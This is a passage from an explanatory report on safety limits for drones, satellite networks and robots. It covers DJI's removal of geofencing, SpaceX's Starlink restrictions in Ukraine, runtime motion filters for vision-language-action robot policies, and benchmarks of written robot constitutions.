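DJI gave several reasons. Regulators now published their own maps, which they had not done in 2013. Since early 2024 the FAA had also enforced Remote ID, a rule that requires drones to broadcast an identifying signal so that the authorities can find the pilot. DJI's main argument was that the operator is responsible for a flight. Welsh compared drones to a Cessna, a light aircraft that will fly wherever its pilot steers it. No regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade, and DJI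 said, without publishing figures, that the same change in Europe, which began in January 2024, had produced no evidence of increased risk.

Saving money may have been one reason. Welsh denied that it had been a focus, but he also said the burden of reviewing applications had been growing exponentially.

The best-informed critic was Brendan Schulman, who ran DJI's policy and legal affairs for most of the fence's existence before leaving for the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2021. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes his view that there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules. The quoted posts give no numbers either, so neither side set out the safety record behind its claims.

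DJI's own earlier statements support Schulman. Its description of the zones said that no flight was permitted in a restricted one, and preventing a drone from taking off is a form of enforcement. Singh's article, on DJI's website, credited the geofence and other voluntary features with an outsized effect on the safety record of drones. These statements conflict with the company's claim in January 2025 that the system had always been a tool for education, not enforcement.

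Welsh mainly answered that the geofence was never going to stop someone who meant harm, because such a person would have disabled it. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) reports that the US Forest Service sorts people who fly into closed airspace over wildfires into the criminal, the careless and the clueless. Welsh's point is fair about criminals, but a geofence does a good deal to stop the other two groups. A warning helps the clueless, but a careless pilot can press "Confirm" as easily as the operators of the Therac-25 pressed the key to proceed.

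Hollister asked why DJI had not kept the geofence around places such as the White House, where few private pilots have reason to fly. Welsh said DJI had considered this but decided that even a few enforced zones would take responsibility away from the operator. This argument is the weakest part of DJI's case, because its evidence of harm concerned rescue flights and roof surveys. DJI could have allowed those flights without removing the geofence around every nuclear plant.

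### The collision over Los Angeles

Four days before the change, on 9 January, a DJI drone hit a Canadian water bomber that was fighting the Palisades fire. The drone's pilot, Peter Akemann, had launched it from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, 2025). He flew it at least 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of the drone. The collision made a hole of about 8 by 15 cm in the aircraft's left wing.

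The plane landed safely, but officials stopped all firefighting flights for half an hour. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that the plane stayed on the ground for four days. A judge sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison.

The fence was still in force on the day of the collision, although many people connected the collision with DJI's announcement. The FAA had also closed the airspace. In theory, the drone should have stopped at the edge of the closed area and hovered there. ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025) reports that Akemann told the court he had lost contact with the drone, but it should still have stopped because the map and the software were on board.

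Welsh's account suggests why it did not. A temporary restriction reaches a drone only if the owner connects to the internet, and many don't before flying. DJI had also let users unlock the area over the fires themselves, because firefighters needed to fly there. But DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, a guide for software developers, indicates that the owner of a Mini 3 Pro, the model involved, had to request even that kind of unlock through DJI's website. Akemann is unlikely to have requested one by accident. NBC Los Angeles quotes his lawyers as saying he had relied on the geofence and that it failed.

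The most likely explanation is that his drone never received the new zone. This is an inference, and HeliOps' *Commercial Drones* contradicts it, reporting that operators' software had already loaded the restriction as a fence that prevented flight. DJI's fence did not prevent the collision, but if the explanation is right, an enforced fence with a current map probably would have. Keeping DJI's fence after 13 January would not have solved the problem of drones missing new zones.

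Remote ID would not have closed the gap either. The rule exempts drones under 250 g, which covers this one, and DJI said it did not know whether the drone had been broadcasting. DJI gave the FBI the buyer's email and shipping details. Even where Remote ID works, it helps the police find a pilot after the drone is in the air, so it protects an aircraft only by deterring pilots or getting officers to them in time. At the Los Angeles fires, a task force with its own detection equipment made 49 detections and intercepts in one day.

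NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* reports 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires, all before DJI's change, compared with 125 over wildfires from 2018 to 2024. The geofence therefore let many drones through, but nobody knows how many others it stopped, because prevented flights aren't reported.

The Forest Service later counted 218 drone sightings over US wildfires in 2025, including 184 at those two fires. The other 34 were at the rest of the year's fires combined, where drone pilots would nearly always have had only warnings. The previous yearly average was about 18. The rise is consistent with Schulman's prediction, but better detection after the collision, more privately owned drones or a different pattern of fires could also explain it.

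Firefighters now have much more to lose from a hard lock, because the Forest Service increased its own drone flights at active fires about 26-fold between 2019 and 2025. Welsh argued that locking the airspace could ground the fire brigade's drones without stopping sightseers, whose drones might not have received the update. A drone can detect its position over a fire, but not whether its pilot is looking for a trapped family or for a friend's house.

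An app that displayed only the FAA's restrictions would give no warning at most wildfires. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* reports that firefighters control 98% of wildfires within 24 hours, before anyone asks for a flight restriction. The department therefore shared fire locations directly with DJI and other companies.

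### A limit held in the network

Limits built into a drone most restrict the operators who are most willing to respect them. The DJI Mavic 3 Pro, which anyone can buy in an American electronics shop, is also heavily used in Ukraine for reconnaissance and for dropping grenades, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. Both sides there fly civilian drones with the maker's limits removed, and neither army needed DJI's agreement because it had physical possession of the drones. An American fire brigade also had possession of its drones, but it waited for DJI to unlock them because it answers to the law and to the public.

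Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, puts the limit where a drone's operator cannot reach it. Ukrainian forces have depended on Starlink since 2022. Russian forces also obtained terminals and began mounting them on attack drones, which let pilots steer the drones from far away. In early February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced restrictions meant to stop this without cutting off Ukrainian users. They limited how fast a terminal could move and still work, and Ukraine began registering its own terminals so that SpaceX could refuse service to unregistered ones.

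Ukrainian officials said within days that Russian units had lost connections along much of the front. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time lost theirs too. It is harder to establish how much Russian use the restrictions ended, and for how long, because most accounts come from people on one side of the war.

The two armies were using the same equipment a few kilometres apart, so a map of forbidden areas could not have done this job, but the register could because it identified each terminal. It resembles DJI's certificates for fire services, but SpaceX could apply it to every terminal at once without asking anyone to install an update. A soldier can modify his dish, but he cannot make SpaceX's satellites carry his traffic. The restriction controls only operations that need the network, so it has no effect on a drone that flies by ordinary radio.

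The same power can be used against a legitimate user. Musk said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine the year before to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine could not overrule him, so a private supplier decided whether an army's operation could go ahead. A developer that offers a language model only through its own cloud has similar power over its customers.

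DJI's limit lasted only as long as the people holding the drones tolerated it, but SpaceX can keep its limit in place for as long as it wants. That control gives better protection against an enemy with a stolen terminal, but it is a greater risk for an ally who depends on the service. An army that worries about another refusal has good reason to buy systems that work without the supplier's network. If it does, the supplier loses its most dependable means of enforcing any limit.

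## Robots run by learned policies: safety training against motion filters

An army that operates robots without a connection to the supplier needs limits that work on board. Engineers can read a hand-written program, see where the robot's arm will go and set the limits to match. But in more and more robots, a trained model instead chooses each movement from camera images and an instruction, and nobody can list those movements in advance.

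Developers can train the model to avoid harm, or they can put a *runtime safety filter* between the model and the motors. The filter checks each proposed movement and changes any that would break a stated limit. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tried both on similar tasks, mostly with robot arms moving groceries and crockery. Much of this work took place in simulation and none involved armed forces, but it allows a fairly direct comparison between a constraint in the model's weights and one outside them.

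### How the model moves an arm

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the sponge into the basket". It outputs a short sequence of movements, each usually a small shift and rotation of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new images and runs the model again. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used a model that returns ten movements at a time for an arm that makes 20 a second, so the model gets new images every half second.

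Developers train most of these models by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the model's weights until its movements resemble the demonstrations. This procedure includes no explicit rule against collisions. If the demonstrators always steered around a glass, the model may learn to avoid glasses, or it may learn only the path they took.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested which of these happens. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations of each of two tasks. In the demonstrations, there were obstacles on the table but never in the way. When the researchers put an obstacle on the direct path, a real arm hit it in all 80 runs. The arm still finished the task in 30% to 70% of runs, depending on the model and task, so a test that counted only finished tasks would have missed the collisions.

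### Training the policy to avoid harm

The direct remedy is to make safety part of what training optimises. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn as much reward as possible. Constrained learning adds a second quantity, a cost that rises with every unsafe event, and a ceiling on it:

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*.

- *R* is the total reward in a run, mainly for completing the task.
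- *C* is the total cost in a run, for example one point per collision.
- *d* is the ceiling, which the developer chooses.
- E[ ] is the average over the runs in training.

A common way to solve this is to maximise E[*R*] − *λ*(E[*C*] − *d*), where *λ* is a penalty weight that training raises when the average cost is above the ceiling and lowers when it is below. *λ* settles at whatever value keeps the average cost at *d*, so the developer doesn't have to guess how many finished tasks a broken glass is worth.

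SafeVLA (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the usual example of this approach for VLAs. Huang and colleagues say that it models safety requirements explicitly and generates many kinds of unsafe and safety-critical behaviour, so that the policy encounters such behaviour during training rather than after deployment. They object that this kind of training imposes no hard limit on the robot in conditions that the training scenarios did not cover.

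The formula has another weakness even within the training scenarios, because the ceiling applies to an average. If *d* is one collision in 20 runs and every collision counts as one point, a policy that never touches a cup but hits a person in every 20th run meets the constraint. A developer can assign more points to hitting people, but the constraint would still only limit how often this happens on average.

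A simpler kind of safety training has the model imitate only safe behaviour. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, building on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. A person marked a few key positions for each task, a conventional motion planner worked out collision-free paths between them, and people screened the results, which left 19,664 demonstrations. The researchers trained eight VLAs on these demonstrations and tested the models among table clutter, beside people, and around objects held in a human hand. Any safety violation ended the run and counted as a failure.

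The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 57% to 63% of runs among table clutter and 51% to 59% around hand-held objects. On the hardest hand-held tasks, which used objects and postures left out of training, the model finished 51% of the tasks. A planner with full knowledge of the scene finished 87% and had no collisions. Cui and colleagues found that increasing the training data for these hardest tasks from 50 demonstrations per task to 500 reduced the model's collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%, or by about a fifth. If every further tenfold increase had the same effect, reaching 1% would take more than nine of them. Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they give little reason to expect that more data alone will bring the rate close to zero.

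The models learned more than a fixed path. When the researchers removed every obstacle, π0.5 moved straight to its target instead of repeating the detours in its demonstrations. But rearranging the objects on the table raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%.

Safety training adds no computation while the robot is running, and it can cover hazards that nobody knows how to write as a formula. But the evidence so far shows only that it reduces collisions, not that it prevents them all, and the improvement is smallest in unfamiliar surroundings, where an operator most needs it.

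### A filter between the policy and the motors

A filter starts from a number, *h*(*x*), that measures the safety margin left when the robot and its surroundings are in state *x*. The safe states are those with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. If a robot must stay at least 0.2 m from a person, then *h* is the gap between them minus 0.2 m.

Checking only that *h* is not yet negative would be too late, because a fast arm at the edge of the safe set cannot stop at once. The filter therefore limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

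d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The constant *α*, measured per second, determines how abruptly the robot may approach the limit. The margin *h* may shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it falls, and not at all when it reaches zero. If the condition holds at every moment, *h* never drops below the curve *h*(0)*e*^(−*αt*), which approaches zero without crossing it, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. Engineers call *h* a *control barrier function* if the robot always has some available movement that satisfies the condition.

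Suppose the person stands still and the robot closes the gap at speed *v*. Then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, and the condition becomes

*v* ≤ *α*(gap − 0.2).

With *α* = 2 per second, this gives:

| Gap to the person | Margin *h* | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

These speed limits apply whatever the policy proposes. At a gap of 0.5 m, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s and leaves a proposed 0.4 m/s unchanged. A fixed force limit would hold the arm to the same low speed even with nobody in the room.

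In three dimensions the filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed movement that satisfies the condition. Let *a* be the gripper velocity that the policy proposes and *n* an arrow of length one pointing from the hazard towards the gripper. The corrected velocity is

*a*′ = *a* + max(0, −*n*·*a* − *αh*) *n*.

The expression in brackets is the excess closing speed, and the filter removes only that. If the policy outputs a motion of 1 m/s towards the person and 0.5 m/s sideways at a gap of 0.5 m, the robot moves at 0.6 m/s towards the person and still at 0.5 m/s sideways. With several hazards or several guarded parts of the arm, there is one inequality for each, and the computer solves them together. Agarwal's filter took about 2 milliseconds per movement on a laptop processor, compared with 177 milliseconds for each run of the model.

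If the person walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the limit becomes *v* ≤ *αh* − *w*. At a gap of 0.5 m and a walking speed of 1 m/s, *v* must be at most −0.4 m/s, so the robot has to back away. At a gap of 0.2 m, it has to retreat as fast as the person walks. An arm bolted to a table soon runs out of room, and then no movement satisfies the condition. The guarantee therefore covers what the robot does to a person, within the limits of its motors, but not everything the person does.

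### Collisions with and without a filter

VLSA, which Hu and colleagues published in 2025, put such a filter on a VLA and supplied the benchmark that most later work uses. At the start of a run, a vision-language model identifies the object the robot is most likely to hit. Depth cameras locate the object, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, from touching the first. The benchmark, SafeLIBERO, adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks, either near the target object or on the robot's path as it carries that object.

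VLSA guards only the gripper against collisions, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) guards the whole arm. It divides the workspace into small cubes, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation for *h* over the free space, with *h* fixed at zero on every surface. In two dimensions, the solution would look like a rubber sheet pinned down along the edges of the obstacles and inflated from below. The sheet's height at each point is the safety margin, which varies smoothly across the free space. The filter checks this margin at closely spaced points all over the arm. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points on that object too. Without those added points, the collision rate was 23.3% instead of 8.8%.

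Speed was the main obstacle to doing this in real time. One update with 1 cm cubes throughout the workspace took 262 milliseconds. Using 3 cm cubes, with a finer grid only around the task, reduced the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard's movement with a camera. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guard only the gripper but also update the obstacles' positions at every step. All these tests used versions of π0.5 in simulation.

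| Filter and test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Tasks finished without filter | Tasks finished with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSA, still obstacles, as re-run by Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% | 27.0% | 49.1% | 68.1% |
| VLPSA, still obstacles | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal, still obstacles | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Agarwal, moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
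| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles (mean of four task groups) | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

The rows from different studies are not strictly comparable, because each study counts collisions differently. Agarwal counts as a collision any run in which the hazard moves more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touched it. His filter reduced the share of runs with recorded contact from 53.9% to 13.2%.

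In each study, the filter removed more than half of the collisions without retraining, and with little or no loss of finished tasks on average. VLSA raised the number of finished tasks, probably because a collision often spoils the task. But in the group of tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA reduced the share of finished tasks from 49.5% to 39.0%. Sometimes the filter pushed the policy off its path, and the policy then reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

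VLPSA caused a third as many collisions as VLSA but also finished fewer tasks. The share of runs that were both safe and successful was about the same, at 52.1% and 54.4%. Which filter is better depends on how much harm a collision would do. Near a person or a detonator, leaving a task unfinished is much better than risking a collision. In a warehouse full of cardboard boxes, finishing more tasks might matter more.

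There is less evidence from real robot arms. In Agarwal's trials, a small arm using the filter touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs and placed the object correctly in 11. Without the filter, it touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs and placed the object correctly in 13. Wilkinson and colleagues had an arm put a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept getting in its way. The margin *h* stayed positive throughout, which is an encouraging result, but from only one trial.

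### When the filter has the wrong picture

Collision rates of 8.8% and even 27% are possible despite a proof that the robot stays safe, because the proof assumes that the filter has the right positions and shapes, reacts continuously and always has a safe movement available. Real systems do not fully meet any of these assumptions. Agarwal states that his collision figures are an empirical result, not a guarantee.

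To find where protection was lost, he also tested a hazard that moves 30 cm away during the run. The collision rate was 46.0% with no filter, 30.3% with a filter that kept using the hazard's initial position, and 22.4% with camera tracking. Even when the simulator supplied the exact position and shape, the rate was 18.4%, so better perception would have prevented only some of the remaining collisions.

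One remaining weakness is a design choice. If no movement satisfies all the conditions, Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original movement and records the event, whereas an interlock on a radiotherapy machine cuts the beam. Park and colleagues have the robot stop instead, which an operator would probably want near people, provided the robot is safe when it stops.

The filter must also guard the right object. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected something else. This is rare, but the same wrong phrase caused the error each time, so a robot in a building with such an object could repeat it every day.

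A robot has to touch some things to do its job, so every filter needs a way to exempt the target. Park and colleagues identify the target using the VLA's attention heads, components that weigh the parts of an image against each other. A few of these heads consistently give the most weight to the object the arm is moving towards, and reading one takes under a millisecond. The filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object stands out clearly, it exempts nothing. With moving obstacles, the collision rate was 26.9%, compared with 70.8% for an imitation of VLSA's design that fixed one obstacle at the start.

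This makes the filter partly dependent on the model it is supposed to check. If the policy is told to pick up a bowl and mistakes a wine glass for it, the attention head will probably point to the glass, and the filter will then exempt the object that needs protection. The method still guards well against clumsy movements on the way to the target, but it is much weaker when the policy chooses the wrong target. That failure was common in LIBERO-Safety, where models often took a safe path to the wrong object.

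### A hazard with two terminals

All these filters keep the arm out of certain regions, but some dangers depend on how objects are positioned relative to each other. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) studied one such danger in simulation in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*. A metal can near one terminal of a charged battery is harmless, but one near both terminals could short-circuit it. They counted a hazard whenever the can came within 20 mm of both. A monitor that reacted to contact did not help, because two-thirds of the hazards involved no contact with anything.

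The researchers tested whether a rule describing the hazard exactly ("not near both terminals") works better than the cruder "not near either terminal". With a suitable margin for each rule, the two performed almost identically, since a can on its way to both terminals nearly always gets close to one of them first. What the robot did after the filter rejected a movement mattered much more. The exact rule with a 20 mm margin gave these results:

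| Response to a rejected movement | Runs with a hazard | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 26.9% | 44.8% |
| Stop moving the gripper | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 1.6% | 42.7% |
| Smallest acceptable change | 14.1% | 46.9% |
| First acceptable option from a list | 21.9% | 50.0% |

Stopping was a poor choice because it left the can beside the battery and the task unfinished. More surprisingly, making the smallest change, as in the barrier method, left about half of the hazards in place. Cao and colleagues explain that a minimal correction keeps the can near the edge of the permitted region, where small errors can push it out, while a retreat moves it well away from the edge.

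The edge of the permitted region was also the distance at which the study counted a hazard, so a can that stayed near the edge had no room for error. A wider margin might have helped the smallest-change method, as it helped the cruder rule. An operator could reasonably conclude that the margin must be wider than the system's likely errors, and that a minimal correction needs a wider margin than a retreat does.

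The study also shows that safety depends on accurate measurements, especially of the load. Errors of typically 20 mm in the terminals' positions raised the cruder rule's hazard rate from 1.6% to 9.4%. Errors of only 10 mm in the can's size raised it to 12.0%, because an underestimate makes the can seem farther from both terminals than it is. The best margin also changed with the load. A robot that picks up whatever people ask for would therefore need to measure each object and adjust its margin, much as a force-limited arm needs a new risk assessment when it picks up a knife.

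### Corrections that leave the policy lost

A motion filter changes what the robot does without changing what the model has learned. After the filter pushes the arm aside, the cameras may show a view unlike any in the demonstrations, and the model's next movement may be poor. The filter corrects that movement too, and the arm can end up hovering safely in front of an obstacle without finding a way past.

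Huang and colleagues tested a filter of the VLSA type on a real arm, with an obstacle across the direct path. The filter ended all the collisions but also reduced the share of tasks π0.5 finished to 5%, or one run in 20. Their remedy, InteR-VLA, changes the demonstrations rather than the filter. All the models had the same 50 basic demonstrations of each task. For the next 150, the demonstrators either took varied routes with nothing in the way or steered around a blocking obstacle on different sides, instead of repeating the usual path.

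| Share of tasks finished | Usual path, no filter | Usual path, filter | Varied routes, filter | Routes around an obstacle, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Close drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Close drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every run in the first column involved a collision, and no run in the other three did. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so differences of 10 points mean little, but the jump from 5% to 65% or more is too large to be due to chance.

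The paper supports the remedy with a short proof based on the triangle inequality. If the new demonstrations cover the states that the robot reaches under the filter better than the old ones do, then adding any share of them improves the coverage. That condition is hard to verify in advance, because the states the robot reaches depend on the policy, the filter and the room, and nobody has that information when collecting demonstrations. Support for it therefore has to come from the experiments. These included tests with unfamiliar obstacles, where both kinds of new demonstration again did better than the usual path.

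The researchers then removed the filter from the retrained π0.5 policies. The policy trained on varied routes avoided familiar obstacles in 80% of runs and unfamiliar ones in 50%. The policy trained on routes around an obstacle avoided them in 65% and 35% of runs. Both did much better than the original policy, which always collided, but the training could not replace the filter. This is the clearest evidence that the filter prevents collisions, while the training lets the robot finish the task after the filter intervenes.

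A filter can also avoid the problem by braking along the planned path instead of leaving it. The robot then stays in familiar states, but it can't get around an obstacle that blocks the path.

### Limits stated in words

Barrier filters need an engineer to define *h*, but an operator would often prefer to type "avoid the milk carton". Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes such a sentence as input. They kept the filter separate from the policy because safety requirements differ between users and settings even for the same task. They also found that adding a constraint to a VLA's instruction can have little effect on what the arm does.

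The filter relies on a second neural network, the *critic*, which receives the camera images, the sentence and a proposed movement. The critic estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if it makes that movement and then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is too low, the filter tests a set of alternatives and chooses the one closest to the original that passes. The method can in principle look further ahead than a barrier function, but the proof no longer applies because the margin is a trained network's estimate.

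In a task where the arm had to move a block past household objects, the unfiltered controller always succeeded but hit a forbidden object in 76% of runs. The filter, working from camera images, reduced collisions to 46% of runs but also reduced success to 40%. It did worse when the arm had to wipe a table, where collisions fell from 84% to 72% and the share of dirt wiped away dropped from 62% to about 6%. It did better when the arm had to pick up coloured blocks in a stated order. With three blocks, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs with the filter and in none without it.

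The sentence clearly had some effect: when the controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it in 74% of runs if the sentence had not mentioned the object and 26% if the sentence had forbidden it. The gap was much smaller for objects that the filter had not seen in training, at 60% and 52%, so forbidding a new object by name would give an operator little protection.

Training the critic on a wider range of rules would require someone or something to label which situations break them. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as judges. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of the violations, and several models classified almost every scene as safe. A rule's wording can also fail to match the scene. In one test the rule mentioned a cube when there were only cylinders, and the filter usually relied on the colour instead. That is sensible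 with toy blocks, but if a bomb technician types "keep off the red wire" and the device has only an orange one, the robot should probably stop and ask.

VLSA gives language a smaller role. A model names the object to avoid, and a geometric constraint keeps the robot at a distance from it. The model can name the wrong object, but when it names the right one, the distance limit is as firm as any other barrier. This only works for limits that depend on position, so it can't determine whether it is safe to hand somebody a bottle of pills.

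### Resetting the limit for a task

For a bomb-disposal team or a rescue crew, the most useful property of a barrier filter is that an operator can change the minimum gap, the value of *α* or the list of forbidden objects in seconds, without the developer's help. Changing a trained constraint requires collecting new demonstrations and training again.

A crew might make such a reset so that the robot can reach a casualty. With the minimum gap set to zero and *α* = 2, the gripper moves from half a metre away to a millimetre away in about three seconds, but it keeps slowing down and in theory never arrives. Setting the gap to −0.05 m lets it make contact at 0.1 m/s, which is slower than the 0.13 m/s that the contact formula allowed a 15 kg robot against a pinned hand. After contact, the distance limit no longer restricts how hard the robot pulls, so a force limit has to take over, and the crew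 may need to relax that as well.

Exempting one object for one task is much safer than switching the filter off altogether. Without the filter, the retrained policies in the InteR-VLA experiments hit obstacles in 20% to 65% of runs. VLPSA already makes such exemptions by clearing the target and the destination from its map of obstacles. In those experiments the software took the targets from the task description, so whoever gives the instruction also lifts the limit. That is acceptable for an object such as a banana, but not for a person. An operator could instead require a separate credential for exemptions that involve people, as DJI did for its locked zones.

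Relaxing a filter does not change what the policy learned in training. A policy trained only on collision-free demonstrations may keep steering around a car door even after the crew permits it to push the door open. Developers who expect customers to need such contact therefore have a reason to train for broad competence, including deliberate contact, and to leave most of the prohibitions to the filter. However, this makes the robot more dangerous if someone steals it or disables the filter.

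Outsiders can also check a filter more easily than a set of weights. An inspector can read the minimum gap and the list of exemptions, and go through the robot's logs to see whether *h* ever fell below zero. But the logs contain the gap as the cameras measured it, so if the cameras missed a person, the logs will show a safe run.

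## Written rules of conduct for general-purpose robots

A robot can hand a child a bottle of bleach without moving fast, touching anyone or breaking a distance limit. A collision filter would not change this motion, because the danger comes from what is in the bottle and who is taking it. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term *semantic safety* for avoiding hazards of this kind. Their examples of such hazards include serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Nobody could list every such hazard in advance, let alone write a formula for each.

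Google DeepMind uses a *robot constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary English that a model consults before the robot acts. The rules are placed in the model's prompt while the robot is working, whereas Anthropic uses a constitution to train its model Claude. Conventional lower-level controllers still limit the robot's force and prevent collisions.

### Rules for a fleet of office robots

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, gave an early constitution, a written set of rules, to a fleet of robots that made 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings over seven months. One model described what a robot's camera showed, and a language model proposed tasks and then checked its proposals. The prompts for both proposing and checking contained the rules. The researchers had not trained the language model for this job, so they could change the rules just by editing text.

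The first rules adapted the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. Ahn and colleagues removed the inaction clause because their robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, since people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. Further rules prohibited tasks involving living things, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book.

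To test the rules, the researchers set up five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without rules, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. The share was 70% with rules in the first prompt, and 83% with rules in both the first prompt and the second check. The second check mattered most when the researchers prompted for dangerous tasks, where it rejected 34 of 36 unacceptable proposals with the rules and only 4 of 36 without them.

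The check did less well in ordinary use, missing 14 of the 31 unacceptable tasks among the 259 proposed. The robots' remote operators rejected those 14. The robots also paused if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and each had a physical stop button.

The constitution also blocked some harmless tasks. For example, the model rejected cutting paper with scissors because scissors are sharp. That precaution is sensible for an experimental robot in an office, but a bomb-disposal team would have to delete the rule before its robot could cut anything.

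### Turning pictures of accidents into rules

People tend to overlook unusual hazards when they write rules by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models generate the rules from pictures instead:

1. They started with a real image of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator made the change.
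3. Gemini invented several situations to go with the new picture and wrote good and bad instructions for each. Cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler.
4. It then wrote rules that would prevent the bad outcomes. One was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

This produced far more rules than a robot could use. The best method of combining them went through the list and added a rule only if it created no ethical conflict and the constitution did not already cover it.

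The researchers also used Gemini to turn 338,265 injury reports from US hospitals into short scenarios, such as a man slicing carrots on a mandoline, with actions that would make an injury more or less likely. The same method can generate rules from injury reports, but the robot constitutions in the tests contained only rules generated from images. The hospital cases supplied test questions, so they are a useful check on whether the rules work for accidents that were not used to write them.

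A model can also revise the rules by repeatedly looking for a case in which following a rule would be wrong and writing an amendment to deal with it. For example, Asimov's first law, read strictly, would stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut in a life-saving operation. The amended version tells the robot to minimise harm, which allows the operation.

People are supposed to review the generated rules and adapt them to each site. One rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would make most robots useless but might suit a healthcare facility. Factory managers might want robots to freeze whenever a person approaches, but hospital robots need to work beside people.

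### Scores with and without a constitution

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. Each question gives a model a situation, often with a picture, and an instruction. The model decides whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The *alignment rate* is the share of answers that match human judgements.

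The researchers also ran the test in an adversary mode, which imitates a compromised model. The prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution it had. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
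| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure is the 84.3% average for the best constitution. In normal mode, that constitution raised the score by only about four points, from 83.6% to 87.7%. Even this comparison somewhat favours the constitution, because "undesirable" is a vaguer test than "violates these rules". Most of the gain in the average came from adversary mode, in which a model without a constitution had only its inverted values to go by.

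Amendments improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. An exception that fixes one case can evidently cause mistakes in others, so anyone who adds one should test the whole constitution again. The best constitution is also too long for most site managers to review, at almost 300,000 characters (roughly 50,000 words), and its length slows the model down. A constitution of 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a much better compromise.

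On the hospital questions, Gemini scored 89.7% without a constitution and 94.7% with six generated rules. This suggests that rules from images carry over to other accidents.

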